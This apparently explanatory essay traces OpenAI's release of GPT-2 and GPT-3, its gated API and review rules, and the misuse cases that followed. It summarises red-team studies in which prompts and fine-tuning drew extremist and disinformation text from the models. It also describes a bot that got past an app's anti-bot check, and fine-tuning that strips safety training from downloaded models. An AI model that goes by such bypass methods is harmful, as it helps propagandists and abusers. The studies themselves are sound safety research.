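# API-only access to GPT-3 and the delayed release of GPT-4 as forms of restraint

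## Ways to release a language model, and the precedent of GPT-2

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are large language models made by the American company OpenAI. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, keeping it on its own servers and letting people use it only through an online service, which was at first limited to approved applicants. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested it for more than six months before launching it in March 2023. Both releases fell between publishing the model for anyone to download and keeping it entirely private. How much restraint this involved depends partly on what a model consists of and what a developer gives away by releasing one.

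### Weights and what they allow

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. OpenAI trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3 and GPT-4, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, to improve its predictions. The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

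Developers usually train the model further after that. Fine-tuning is further training on extra data to change how a finished model behaves. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, for example, and could then ask it for a review with a given star rating. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those rated highly. Developers also organise red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail or do harm. The developers then fix the faults with more training or with filters on inputs and outputs.

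How well those repairs hold depends on who has the weights. An API (application programming interface) lets users send text to a model and receive its output while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that a developer who hosts a model this way can update the safety filters, watch for patterns of abuse, cut off a customer or shut the model down. The developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy, and whoever has that copy can run it without the filters and fine-tune away the safety training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning can weaken safety training by accident, even when the dataset is harmless. Once one skilled person has removed the safeguards, anyone with the altered copy can pass it on to people who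 could not have made it themselves.

The same freedom also has legitimate uses. With the weights, a researcher can study the model's internal workings, a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of a less common language can adapt it to their needs. An API allows much less of this. Some APIs let customers fine-tune the model, but the altered copy stays on the developer's servers and under the developer's rules.

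The size of the largest models somewhat limits who can misuse them once they are published, because running and altering them takes expensive hardware and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse of published frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. GPT-2 was too small for its size to limit misuse much. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models, had adapted the smallest version to run on iPhones before the end of 2019.

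### The range of release choices

There are many steps between keeping a language model secret and publishing it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts them into six levels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses seven. Five are enough to classify GPT-2 and its successors.

| Release choice | What outsiders can do | Example | Can the developer reverse it? |
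|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Read about the model, if the developer announces it | Gopher (DeepMind) | Yes, by opening access later |
| Selected partners | Study or use the model under an agreement | Full GPT-2, May to November 2019 | Yes on the developer's own servers; doubtful once partners hold the file |
| Gated API | Send text and receive output, after approval | GPT-3 in 2020 | Yes, customer by customer |
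| Open API | The same, without individual vetting | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| Published weights | Download, run, copy and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | No |

A developer can release a model's weights at any time but cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Download sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, but copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere remain. A developer who is unsure of the risks therefore has a reason to start with a release method near the top of the table and move down later.

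Sharing a model with partners is less secure than it looks, because every extra partner who holds a copy adds to the risk of a leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman. Withdrawing access also doesn't remove the text users have already generated from circulation, and competitors who have seen what a model can do still know that building one is worthwhile.

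### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company released a technical paper and a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

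OpenAI wrote in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It quoted this line in the GPT-2 announcement and suggested that the time might have come. OpenAI described its decision as an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. Press coverage was less careful, and by November the model was notorious enough for The Next Web to run the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

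Many researchers disliked the decision, which departed from AI laboratories' normal practice of sharing their trained models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported a largely negative reaction among academics who work on language processing. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to attract media attention. Others approved. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how their releases could be misused.

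From May, OpenAI followed a policy it called staged release, under which it would publish progressively larger versions and study the effects of each before publishing the next. The smallest version, released in February, had 124 million weights. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model came out on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

Four universities and institutes worked on the larger versions in the meantime, under non-commercial agreements or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions, and the scores rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the full model. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But a terrorism research centre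 at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce propaganda for white supremacist, jihadist and other ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught text from the full model about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had written in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better.

So the company published despite two remaining worries, because other considerations weighed more. One was that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, describes how the company monitored public forums. It saw some discussion of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and this had declined by mid-May. This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The report acknowledges that criminal groups and states are hard to observe, and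 for much of the period hardly anyone outside OpenAI and its partners had the full-size model to misuse. The lack of observed misuse was informative about the smaller versions and the level of interest, but it could not show what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February.

OpenAI also considered that GPT-2 was no longer much of a secret. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. A student at the Technical University of Munich decided against publishing a replica after talking to other researchers, but students at Brown University published theirs, partly to prove that it could be done. By November other developers had released even larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing its release schedule mainly to give the field a full test case. According to Bengio and colleagues, it then published no further language model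 weights until August 2025.

### What counts as restraint

Restraint means holding back a release, or part of one, that the developer could have made and would have gained from. A laboratory that would have lost money by publishing gives up nothing by not publishing. To judge a case, one has to ask what the developer held back, from whom, for how long, and what it gave up by doing so.

OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger GPT-2 models from everyone except its partners for up to 264 days. Withholding a model, however, delays only the people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which each group finds a substitute at some yearly rate $\lambda$. The chance that a group has a substitute after $t$ years is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, so withholding still makes a difference only with probability $e^{-\lambda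 t}$. The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. At those rates, attackers would have a 61% chance of holding a substitute after one year and defenders 50%, so withholding would delay defenders somewhat more than attackers.

Those rates are assumptions, and they leave out casual wrongdoers, who have almost no substitutes for the model. Withholding it may stop them altogether. OpenAI took roughly this view of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly malicious users with low or moderate skill.

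It is harder to determine how much OpenAI lost by delaying GPT-2's full release. It was not selling the model, so it gave up no obvious revenue. It lost some goodwill among researchers and spent effort negotiating agreements with partners, but it also gained attention. *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, a 2026 retrospective in The Decoder, dates the public's awareness of OpenAI to this episode. Critics who suspected a publicity exercise were right that OpenAI benefited, though they could not prove that publicity was its motive.

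Once a company sells access, the difficulty gets worse. Commey describes a private laboratory as choosing the release policy $r$ with the highest value of

$$U(r) = \pi_r - \chi J_r$$

where $\pi_r$ is the profit under that policy, $J_r$ is the harm that follows (with later harm counting for less), and $\chi$ is the share of the harm that the laboratory treats as its own concern. Suppose it is comparing an API, A, with published weights, W, and expects the API to do less harm. If the API also earns more, the API wins for every value of $\chi$, including zero. An outsider who sees the laboratory choose the API has learned nothing about how much it cares. If publishing would have earned more, the laboratory chooses the API only when

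$$\chi > \frac{\pi_W - \pi_A}{J_W - J_A}$$

and the choice is then evidence of a concern at least that strong.

Scholars of international relations make the same point about promises between states. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements or actions that carry a penalty if the sender backs down. Patell and Guest (2026) add in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the penalty must exceed what an actor with bad intentions would gain by breaking its word, or that actor would send the signal too.

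The GPT-3 API earned money for OpenAI and kept the model under its control, and OpenAI (2020) gave both as reasons for it. The mixed motive does not weaken the controls, since a spammer who loses access has lost it whatever the company's reasons. It does affect how long the controls are likely to last, because a company that withholds its weights for profit has no reason to continue once withholding them stops being profitable. Because selling access makes money, choosing it over publishing the weights is weak evidence of restraint by itself. Turning away applicants and holding back a finished model for months are stronger evidence, because both mean giving up revenue.

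## The GPT-3 API: OpenAI's reasons and its rules in 2020

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 in a paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The largest version had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. If a user showed it one faulty English sentence with its correction, it would usually correct another faulty sentence without fine-tuning. OpenAI did not release the weights.

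On 11 June OpenAI announced the API, its first commercial product. Access began as a private beta for testers OpenAI had selected, and VentureBeat reported that it would be free for the first two months. Early testers included Reddit, the legal technology company Casetext and the Middlebury Institute, whose researchers had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. In July OpenAI was still admitting applicants a few at a time, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (2020). On 18 September it expanded the rules attached to the announcement to require its approval before developers released any application built on GPT-3 to the public. Four days later, Microsoft announced that it had an exclusive licence to the model.

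The API was a change of plan for OpenAI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It said it would instead license some of its technology to Microsoft. TechTalks' *Why the nonprofit OpenAI made GPT-3 a commercial product* quotes the passage. By September 2020, OpenAI had both built a product and licensed technology to Microsoft.

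### The three reasons for an API

OpenAI's announcement gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the models. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Many of the models were too large for anyone except bigger companies to run, so an API would make them available to smaller companies. And if people misused a model, OpenAI could change who had access, which it could not do after publishing the weights.

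OpenAI needed revenue to cover GPT-3's costs. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) gives estimates of $4.6 million to $12 million for training the model. Dale's *GPT-3* (2020), a review of the model's commercial uses, reports leaked prices for the API. OpenAI planned to charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, and the larger monthly plan offered 10 million tokens for $400. A customer on that plan would pay $4,800 a year, so OpenAI would have needed about 960 of them for a year to recover the lower estimate and 2,500 to recover the higher one, not counting the costs of staff and of running the model.

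Selling access also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep the weights private, because any cloud company could have hosted a published GPT-3 and undercut OpenAI's prices. That reason would have applied equally to a harmless model, and it depends on nobody else offering a similar model. InfoQ quotes a reader of the technology forum Hacker News who expected researchers to match GPT-3 with smaller, cheaper open models within a few months or a year.

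The argument about size can be checked with some arithmetic. Computers commonly store each weight of a model like GPT-3 in two bytes, so the weights take up

$$175 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 350 \times 10^{9} \text{ bytes} = 350 \text{ GB}$$

Large models run on graphics processors, and run quickly only if all the weights fit in the processors' own memory. Nvidia's V100, a common data-centre processor at the time, had at most 32 GB, and its successor, the A100, released in May 2020, had 40 GB. GPT-3 would have needed at least eleven V100s or nine A100s, and somewhat more in practice, because the processors also need memory for the text they are processing. The full GPT-2 needs only 3 GB at the same precision, which fits on an ordinary gaming card.

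OpenAI was right that few small companies could have run GPT-3 themselves. The hardware and the skill needed to spread one model across many processors were bigger obstacles than the electricity. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* puts the energy for generating 100 pages at about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few cents.

But this is a reason to offer an API, not to withhold the weights. OpenAI could have offered the API and released the weights too. Small businesses would still have paid someone to host the model, while universities and companies with enough processors could have run and studied their own copies. The argument also fails for the smaller models. The second-largest version of GPT-3 had 13 billion weights, which take up 26 GB at two bytes each and fit on a single V100, yet OpenAI kept it private too. When OpenAI later described its decision to the NTIA, the US agency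 that advises the government on telecommunications policy, it quoted its reasons about revenue and misuse but left out the one about size.

Misuse is a better reason for withholding the weights, although GPT-3's size weakens it somewhat, because most spammers, like most businesses, could not have afforded to run the model. The remaining danger came from well-funded groups, such as state propaganda agencies, and from anyone who might host a published copy for others without rules. Someone could also have shrunk the model. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, suggested that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, might shrink GPT-3 to a manageable size for specific tasks, though nobody had yet tried it on a model that large.

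OpenAI had little evidence of an immediate threat. Its researchers kept monitoring online forums after GPT-2's release, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that they had since found fewer experiments with misuse and no successful deployments. Professional threat analysts told them that state-sponsored groups had not visibly changed their operations. The researchers concluded that the threat from people with low or moderate skill was "not immediate". One obstacle for such people was the model's unreliability. If a disinformation bot writes nonsense even 1% of the time, someone still has to check its posts, which limits how many it can publish. The researchers expected later models to be more reliable and therefore more attractive to malicious users. They were also concerned that GPT-3 could already write several paragraphs that people found hard to tell from human writing.

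OpenAI's argument about misuse rested on its uncertainty about what people would do with GPT-3. With an API, the company could start with a few users and admit more as it learned. That reasoning can justify withholding a model even when the expected harm is small, as long as waiting does little harm. It also applies to the 13-billion-weight model, unlike the argument about size.

### Getting an application approved

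A company that wanted to build GPT-3 into a product needed OpenAI's permission twice. It first had to apply for access to the API and wait. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of these applications by 22 September (OpenAI, 2020). During the summer OpenAI relied mainly on this first stage, and it said in July that it had individually vetted the users of the private beta. Once admitted, a developer could experiment fairly freely, but under the September rules each product had to pass OpenAI's production review before it could go live.

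In these reviews OpenAI asked whether it currently supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users would be. On a later version of the review form, since withdrawn, developers described their application in no more than five lines and stated how much text a user could enter and how much the model could return. They also sent a short video of the application in use, which had to include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI said it would typically respond within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or, in some cases, a refusal.

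This was a fairly light inspection, based on a demonstration that the developer had prepared and the developer's own account of the safeguards. It did at least make developers think about abuse before launch, and it gave OpenAI a record to compare with what the application later did. According to Tingiris (2021), in the developer handbook *Exploring GPT-3*, the review was also meant to help OpenAI and its customers plan for the computing capacity each application would need, so safety was not the only possible reason for a delay.

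Checks continued after approval. OpenAI expected developers to explain how they would monitor their users, and it could cut off a developer at any time. It had also added a toxic-language filter that was on by default. At launch it had said that it would end access for "obviously harmful" uses, such as harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). In September it extended this to applications with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users", so even a well-intentioned developer could lose access if they did too little to limit misuse by users.

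### Why OpenAI was wary of open-ended applications

These decisions depended heavily on how open-ended an application was. OpenAI considered an application open-ended if it allowed "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts", a prompt being the text a user gives the model. The simplest example would be a website that sends whatever a visitor types to GPT-3 and displays the result. The site's owner is in effect reselling access to the model, so if OpenAI approves the owner, it also gives access to every visitor without vetting them.

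A narrow application gives its users much less access to GPT-3. Tingiris builds one that answers questions only from a file of answers the developer wrote, so a user could not get a thousand fake product reviews from it. Tingiris concludes that OpenAI would almost always approve such an application under its guidelines.

Most useful applications fall between these two. OpenAI named seven constraints that could make text generation safer:

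| Constraint | How it can limit harm |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person reads the text and decides whether to use it |
| Restrictions on end users | Only certain people, such as a company's staff, can use the application |
| Post-processing of outputs | Software corrects or trims the text before the user receives it |
| Content filtration | Software blocks toxic or prohibited material |
| Limits on input and output length | Users cannot give long instructions or receive whole articles |
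| Active monitoring | The developer looks for abuse while the application is running |
| Topicality limitations | The application handles only certain subjects |

Some of these constraints work better against accidents than against malice. A human in the loop can catch an offensive or false sentence, but offers no protection if that human is the spammer. Length limits and restrictions on users work even against malicious users, because they make it slower or harder to produce text in bulk. An application with several constraints would therefore have been safer than one with a single constraint.

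OpenAI didn't ban open-ended applications outright. One of the first companies to test the API was Latitude, whose game AI Dungeon invents the story as the player goes along. The writing tools that Dale found on the market by December 2020 were much less open-ended, drafting emails or advertising copy for users to accept, reject or edit.

Dale approved of OpenAI's attention to open-ended uses but doubted that the process would work well once there were many more applications and the ethical questions became less clear. He expected dilemmas like those Facebook and Twitter face in moderating content. He also thought OpenAI should have gone further and warned developers against any use in which the truth of the output matters. GPT-3 could give a fluent but wrong answer, and a user who did not already know the right one could not tell. Dale's example was FitnessAI, which was already using GPT-3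 to answer fitness questions. Bad advice from such an application can injure someone even if the application is narrow in OpenAI's sense.

### What Microsoft received

API customers could choose between four models of different sizes, according to an early user's summary on AIhub, but could not fine-tune any of them. OpenAI had, however, advertised training on customers' own examples as a feature of the API.

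Microsoft got much more than API access. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) explains that only Microsoft would have access to the underlying code and could therefore embed, repurpose and modify GPT-3 as it pleased. Reports at the time generally used the word "code", but modifying a model also requires its weights. Microsoft (2020) said it would use GPT-3 in its own products and services and develop AI systems for its customers.

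The word "exclusive" caused some confusion because OpenAI kept selling access to the same model. It meant that no other outside company would get this kind of licence. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described the partnership similarly in 2026, when he testified at the trial of a lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity to a business. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), he said Microsoft had an exclusive licence to develop commercial products from OpenAI's technology, while OpenAI kept the right to do the same. He also said that access to the technology had been central to Microsoft's willingness to invest.

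OpenAI and Microsoft did not disclose the terms of the licence in 2020, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's rules on use also applied to Microsoft's products. The licence doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's concern about misuse, because Microsoft was an identifiable company with a reputation to protect, and giving it the model was far less risky than giving it to everyone. But it shows that OpenAI was willing to give up sole control of the model for a sufficiently valuable partner, while universities that might have studied the weights got the API at most.

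### The dispute over OpenAI's motives

According to MIT Technology Review, many people speculated in 2019 that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 partly so that it could license it later. OpenAI then released GPT-2 for free, which counts against the suspicion in that case, but it later sold access to GPT-3 and granted a licence for it. Hern (2020), in *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous*, described the API as "a rentable version" of a tool that OpenAI had once considered too dangerous to release.

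The Microsoft licence drew harsher reactions. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that OpenAI "should be renamed ClosedAI" and was effectively a for-profit company. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, wrote that the deal seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured the company, according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI’s GPT-3*.

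On the day the API launched, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the charge that the company was selling out. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) quotes him borrowing a line from Walt Disney, "We don't make movies to make money, we make money to make more movies", and saying that OpenAI could not succeed in its mission without such products. Altman also said that selling software would teach the company how useful its technology was. After OpenAI licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, an OpenAI spokesperson told Vice (*OpenAI Exclusively Licensed Its Language-Generating Software to Microsoft*) that nothing would change for users of the API. This addressed customers' fear of losing access, but not critics' objection that Microsoft had more access than anyone else.

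Some outsiders accepted the commercial argument. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told GeekWire that OpenAI had to become more commercial to compete with corporate labs and was still working to benefit humanity.

Other critics thought OpenAI was being too free with GPT-3. In July Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, warned that it could easily produce toxic language that spreads harmful biases. OpenAI's researchers had found some of these biases themselves. When they gave GPT-3 the start of a sentence about a person's job, it was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one for 83% of the 388 occupations they tried. Altman replied that he shared Pesenti's concern, according to Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias* (2020), and said that OpenAI had started with a closed beta partly so it could do safety reviews before applications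 went fully live.

The critics' case looks strongest in the comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI published GPT-2 in November 2019 after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Six months later it had found no successful misuse and judged that ordinary wrongdoers were not an immediate threat, yet it did not publish GPT-3. One change was the commercial value of its work. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, told the newsletter Tech Brew (*On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman*, 2020) that GPT-3 and the API were OpenAI's first general-purpose system to be "immediately commercially valuable".

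GPT-3 was also considerably more capable than GPT-2, so evidence about GPT-2 was a poor guide to it. And OpenAI could now give people the model's benefits without giving them the weights, so it had to give up less to be cautious than it had in 2019. Safety and revenue both favoured the API, so the choice alone doesn't show how much each motivated OpenAI. Calling safety a "cover" for revenue is probably wrong, since OpenAI put revenue first in its public list of reasons.

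Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He testified in 2026 that he had stopped paying the rent on its offices in 2020 because the GPT-3 licence had made him lose trust in Altman, according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. Nadella testified that Musk had never contacted him to object to the licence, GeekWire reported. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case concerned Musk's donations and OpenAI's duties as a charity. The judge had told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, so the verdict provides little evidence about why OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights.

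### How much OpenAI held back

OpenAI withheld the weights of every GPT-3 model and limited what people could do with the service. But its published paper gave the model's size, roughly what text it had learned from and how much computation the training took, which was enough for a well-funded rival to start building its own. OpenAI therefore mainly held back people who could neither build such a model nor get approval to use this one, including would-be spammers but also many ordinary developers and academics. Dale pointed out that the leaked prices, which started at $100 a month for anything beyond a small free allowance, would have kept out some researchers even after approval.

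The limits on use were temporary. OpenAI ended the waitlist in November 2021, 17 months after the launch, and from November 2022 developers no longer had to register their applications, according to a change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies*. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages until the full model was public, but for GPT-3 it promised only to "broaden access over time", not to release the weights.

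OpenAI gave up some goodwill by not releasing GPT-3's weights, along with whatever it might have learned from outside researchers who had their own copies. The decision probably didn't lose it any money, since publishing the weights would have helped its competitors.

Keeping applicants waiting could have cost more. If 10,000 of the tens of thousands of applicants had been willing to pay $100 a month, OpenAI would have lost $1 million in revenue for each month it made them wait after the free trial. That figure is a guess and probably too high, because many applicants were only curious and OpenAI may not have had enough processors to serve them all.

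The rule on open-ended applications is better evidence of restraint. OpenAI charged by the token, so an application that produced large amounts of text for anyone who asked would have been among the most profitable for it, yet this was the kind it was most reluctant to approve. A purely commercial company might have adopted the same rule for fear of a scandal. Still, OpenAI was giving up immediate revenue to avoid harm that it was not sure would happen, and how much it gave up depended on how strictly it applied the rule.

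## What the access rules caught, and how they were loosened, 2020–2022

While most applicants were still waiting for access to GPT-3, OpenAI gave access to two groups of researchers who wanted to see what harm the model could do. A group from the Middlebury Institute tried to make it write extremist text, and a group at CSET tried to make it write disinformation. OpenAI gathered its own evidence later by watching what its customers and their users did.

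### What approved researchers could make GPT-3 write

The Middlebury researchers had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 on the manifestos of white supremacist killers. This took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine, chosen to match the resources of an extremist without a sponsor, and the resulting model wrote everything in the style of a manifesto. With GPT-3, they needed only a short prompt (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*).

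Their clearest test was about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret group that controls the world. When they asked GPT-3 whether QAnon was really a military intelligence official, it answered that there was no evidence of this. When they put three questions with conspiratorial answers at the start of the prompt and asked again, it answered yes. It also gave conspiratorial answers about vaccines, which the three examples didn't mention.

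Other prompts produced threads among several users in the style of Iron March, a defunct neo-Nazi forum. GPT-3 also wrote antisemitic comments in Russian from English instructions, though with more grammatical mistakes than in English. The researchers took every sample from their first or second attempt at a prompt to avoid picking out the most alarming results.

McGuffie and Newhouse judged the text by whether it had features that earlier research links to radicalisation, such as building a strong group identity. They did not test it on readers, but recommended a survey. Their study therefore shows how little effort it took to produce the text, but not whether the text would recruit anyone. They called OpenAI's preventive measures strong and worried more about an unregulated copy of the model. Since they had produced all this material through the API, the strength of those measures presumably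 came more from vetting and monitoring users than from preventing the model from writing such text.

CSET published its study, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, in May 2021. OpenAI had given CSET's researchers free access to GPT-3, and they tested it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. In some tasks, a person wrote the prompts and selected or edited the output, an arrangement the study calls a human-machine team.

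| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Did well, and more consistently after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten with a different slant | Did reasonably well in a small test |
| Seeding | New conspiracy theories | Easily copied QAnon's style; effect on followers unclear |
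| Wedging | Messages aimed at members of a particular group, such as a religion | With human help, credible messages within minutes |
| Persuasion | Messages meant to change people's views | With human help, changed answers in a survey |

The survey covered two foreign policy questions, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and sanctions on China. Respondents read short messages that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected, then gave their opinions. After people read five messages, the share who opposed sanctions on China doubled. That is a large effect for so little text, though the researchers' selection contributed to it. The survey doesn't show how long the change lasted or how many people would have read the same messages on social media.

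In a later experiment, researchers took six English-language articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics (Stanford HAI, 2024). *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that American respondents who read GPT-3's versions were nearly as persuaded as those who read the real propaganda from Iran or Russia. GPT-3 would therefore have appealed to a propagandist mainly because it wrote quickly and cheaply.

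CSET considered its results a low estimate, because a real campaign would have more resources and fewer scruples. It also thought governments such as China's and Russia's could almost certainly train and run a similar system if they wanted to. If so, OpenAI's access rules would mostly have held back smaller operators. CSET recommended that defenders target the fake accounts that spread disinformation instead of trying to determine who or what wrote it.

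### Abuse through applications

An early case of misuse by a member of the public came in October 2020. A Reddit user called thegentlemetre spent a week posting long replies on a popular forum, sometimes within a minute of the question. Gizmodo Australia reported that the writer Philip Winston became suspicious and raised the matter on a forum about GPT-3. People there traced the replies to Philosopher AI, an application built on the model, partly because they tended to be six paragraphs long, the application's limit. Its developer, Murat Ayfer, confirmed this and blocked the bot. Someone had reverse-engineered the iPhone app to get around the test meant to keep bots out.

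The bot's replies were mostly harmless, but its operator got a week of automated access without applying to OpenAI. According to Gizmodo Australia, outsiders noticed the bot and the developer stopped it.

AI Dungeon was a much more serious case. Latitude launched the game on GPT-2 in December 2019 and moved it to GPT-3 in July 2020. Players could type whatever they wanted their character to do or say, so the game was about as open-ended as an application could be. OpenAI used the game in its marketing and, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), exempted Latitude from the filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content that most customers had to use.

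OpenAI said that in April 2021 a new monitoring system found that some players of Latitude's game AI Dungeon were getting it to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. "This is not the future for AI that any of us want," Altman said. Latitude's later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, says instead that Latitude learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that it started the discussions with OpenAI. Both companies could be right about what they found. But players had been complaining online since the game's first months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, so OpenAI could have learned of the problem before it supplied GPT-3.

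Latitude believed that OpenAI might shut the game down unless it either built its own filters very quickly or adopted OpenAI's, which would also have blocked consensual sex and fantasy violence. It built its own, but badly. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without setting off a warning. The system automatically banned some people by mistake, and Latitude's staff began reading private stories, which AI Dungeon says they had to do to comply with OpenAI's policy. The game's rating in Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*.

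Latitude banned some players for text the game's model had written. It had fine-tuned the model on stories it had not screened properly, some of which contained unsafe material. Latitude removed those stories and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI had also trained its underlying model on unsafe material. The game kept producing unsafe scenes unprompted.

The investigation also exposed players' private writing. In May 2021, about 100 passages from AI Dungeon stories appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. OpenAI had given the stories to a labelling company without Latitude's knowledge or permission, and that company had used another firm, Taskup, the contractor's employer. The contractor claimed to have information that could identify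 a player, but it never became public. Latitude was slow to tell its players, partly because OpenAI had to approve its announcements at the time.

Latitude and OpenAI reached a compromise in August. When a player's text set off OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking it, as Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes. Latitude's rules still banned sexual content involving children, so the change mainly helped players who wrote about adult sex and violence. OpenAI had kept this material off its service, but players could now write it with a slower model that OpenAI did not control. Latitude also stopped reading players' stories that month.

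In early 2022 Latitude moved AI Dungeon to Jurassic-1, a model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, according to *AI Dungeon's Synthetic Story and Pictures Released on Steam Gaming Platform*. AI21 had an interest in criticising OpenAI, a competitor, but AI21 Labs (2022) cites the cost of running the game as well as OpenAI's restrictions as Latitude's problems. By then, customers could avoid OpenAI's rules by buying access to other companies' models.

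OpenAI also acted against an application that it agreed had benefited users. In 2020 the game designer Jason Rohrer used a login borrowed from a tester to build Project December, a website where people could talk to GPT-3 as a character they chose for it. One user, Joshua Barbeau, gave it the personality of his dead fiancée and found that the conversations eased his grief. When Rohrer asked for a larger quota in 2021, OpenAI replied that the site broke its rules in many ways. The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead* lists OpenAI's three conditions: Rohrer had to stop users from designing their own characters, filter sensitive topics, and monitor conversations for toxic language.

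Rohrer argued that only a system that understood language as well as GPT-3 could judge whether text was safe, and GPT-3 was the system OpenAI distrusted. OpenAI was not persuaded and cut the site off in September 2021, enforcing its rule on open-ended applications without pointing to anyone the site had harmed. The case also shows a weakness in the vetting, since the site had served the public for about a year through a login OpenAI had issued to someone else.

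### The misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it saw

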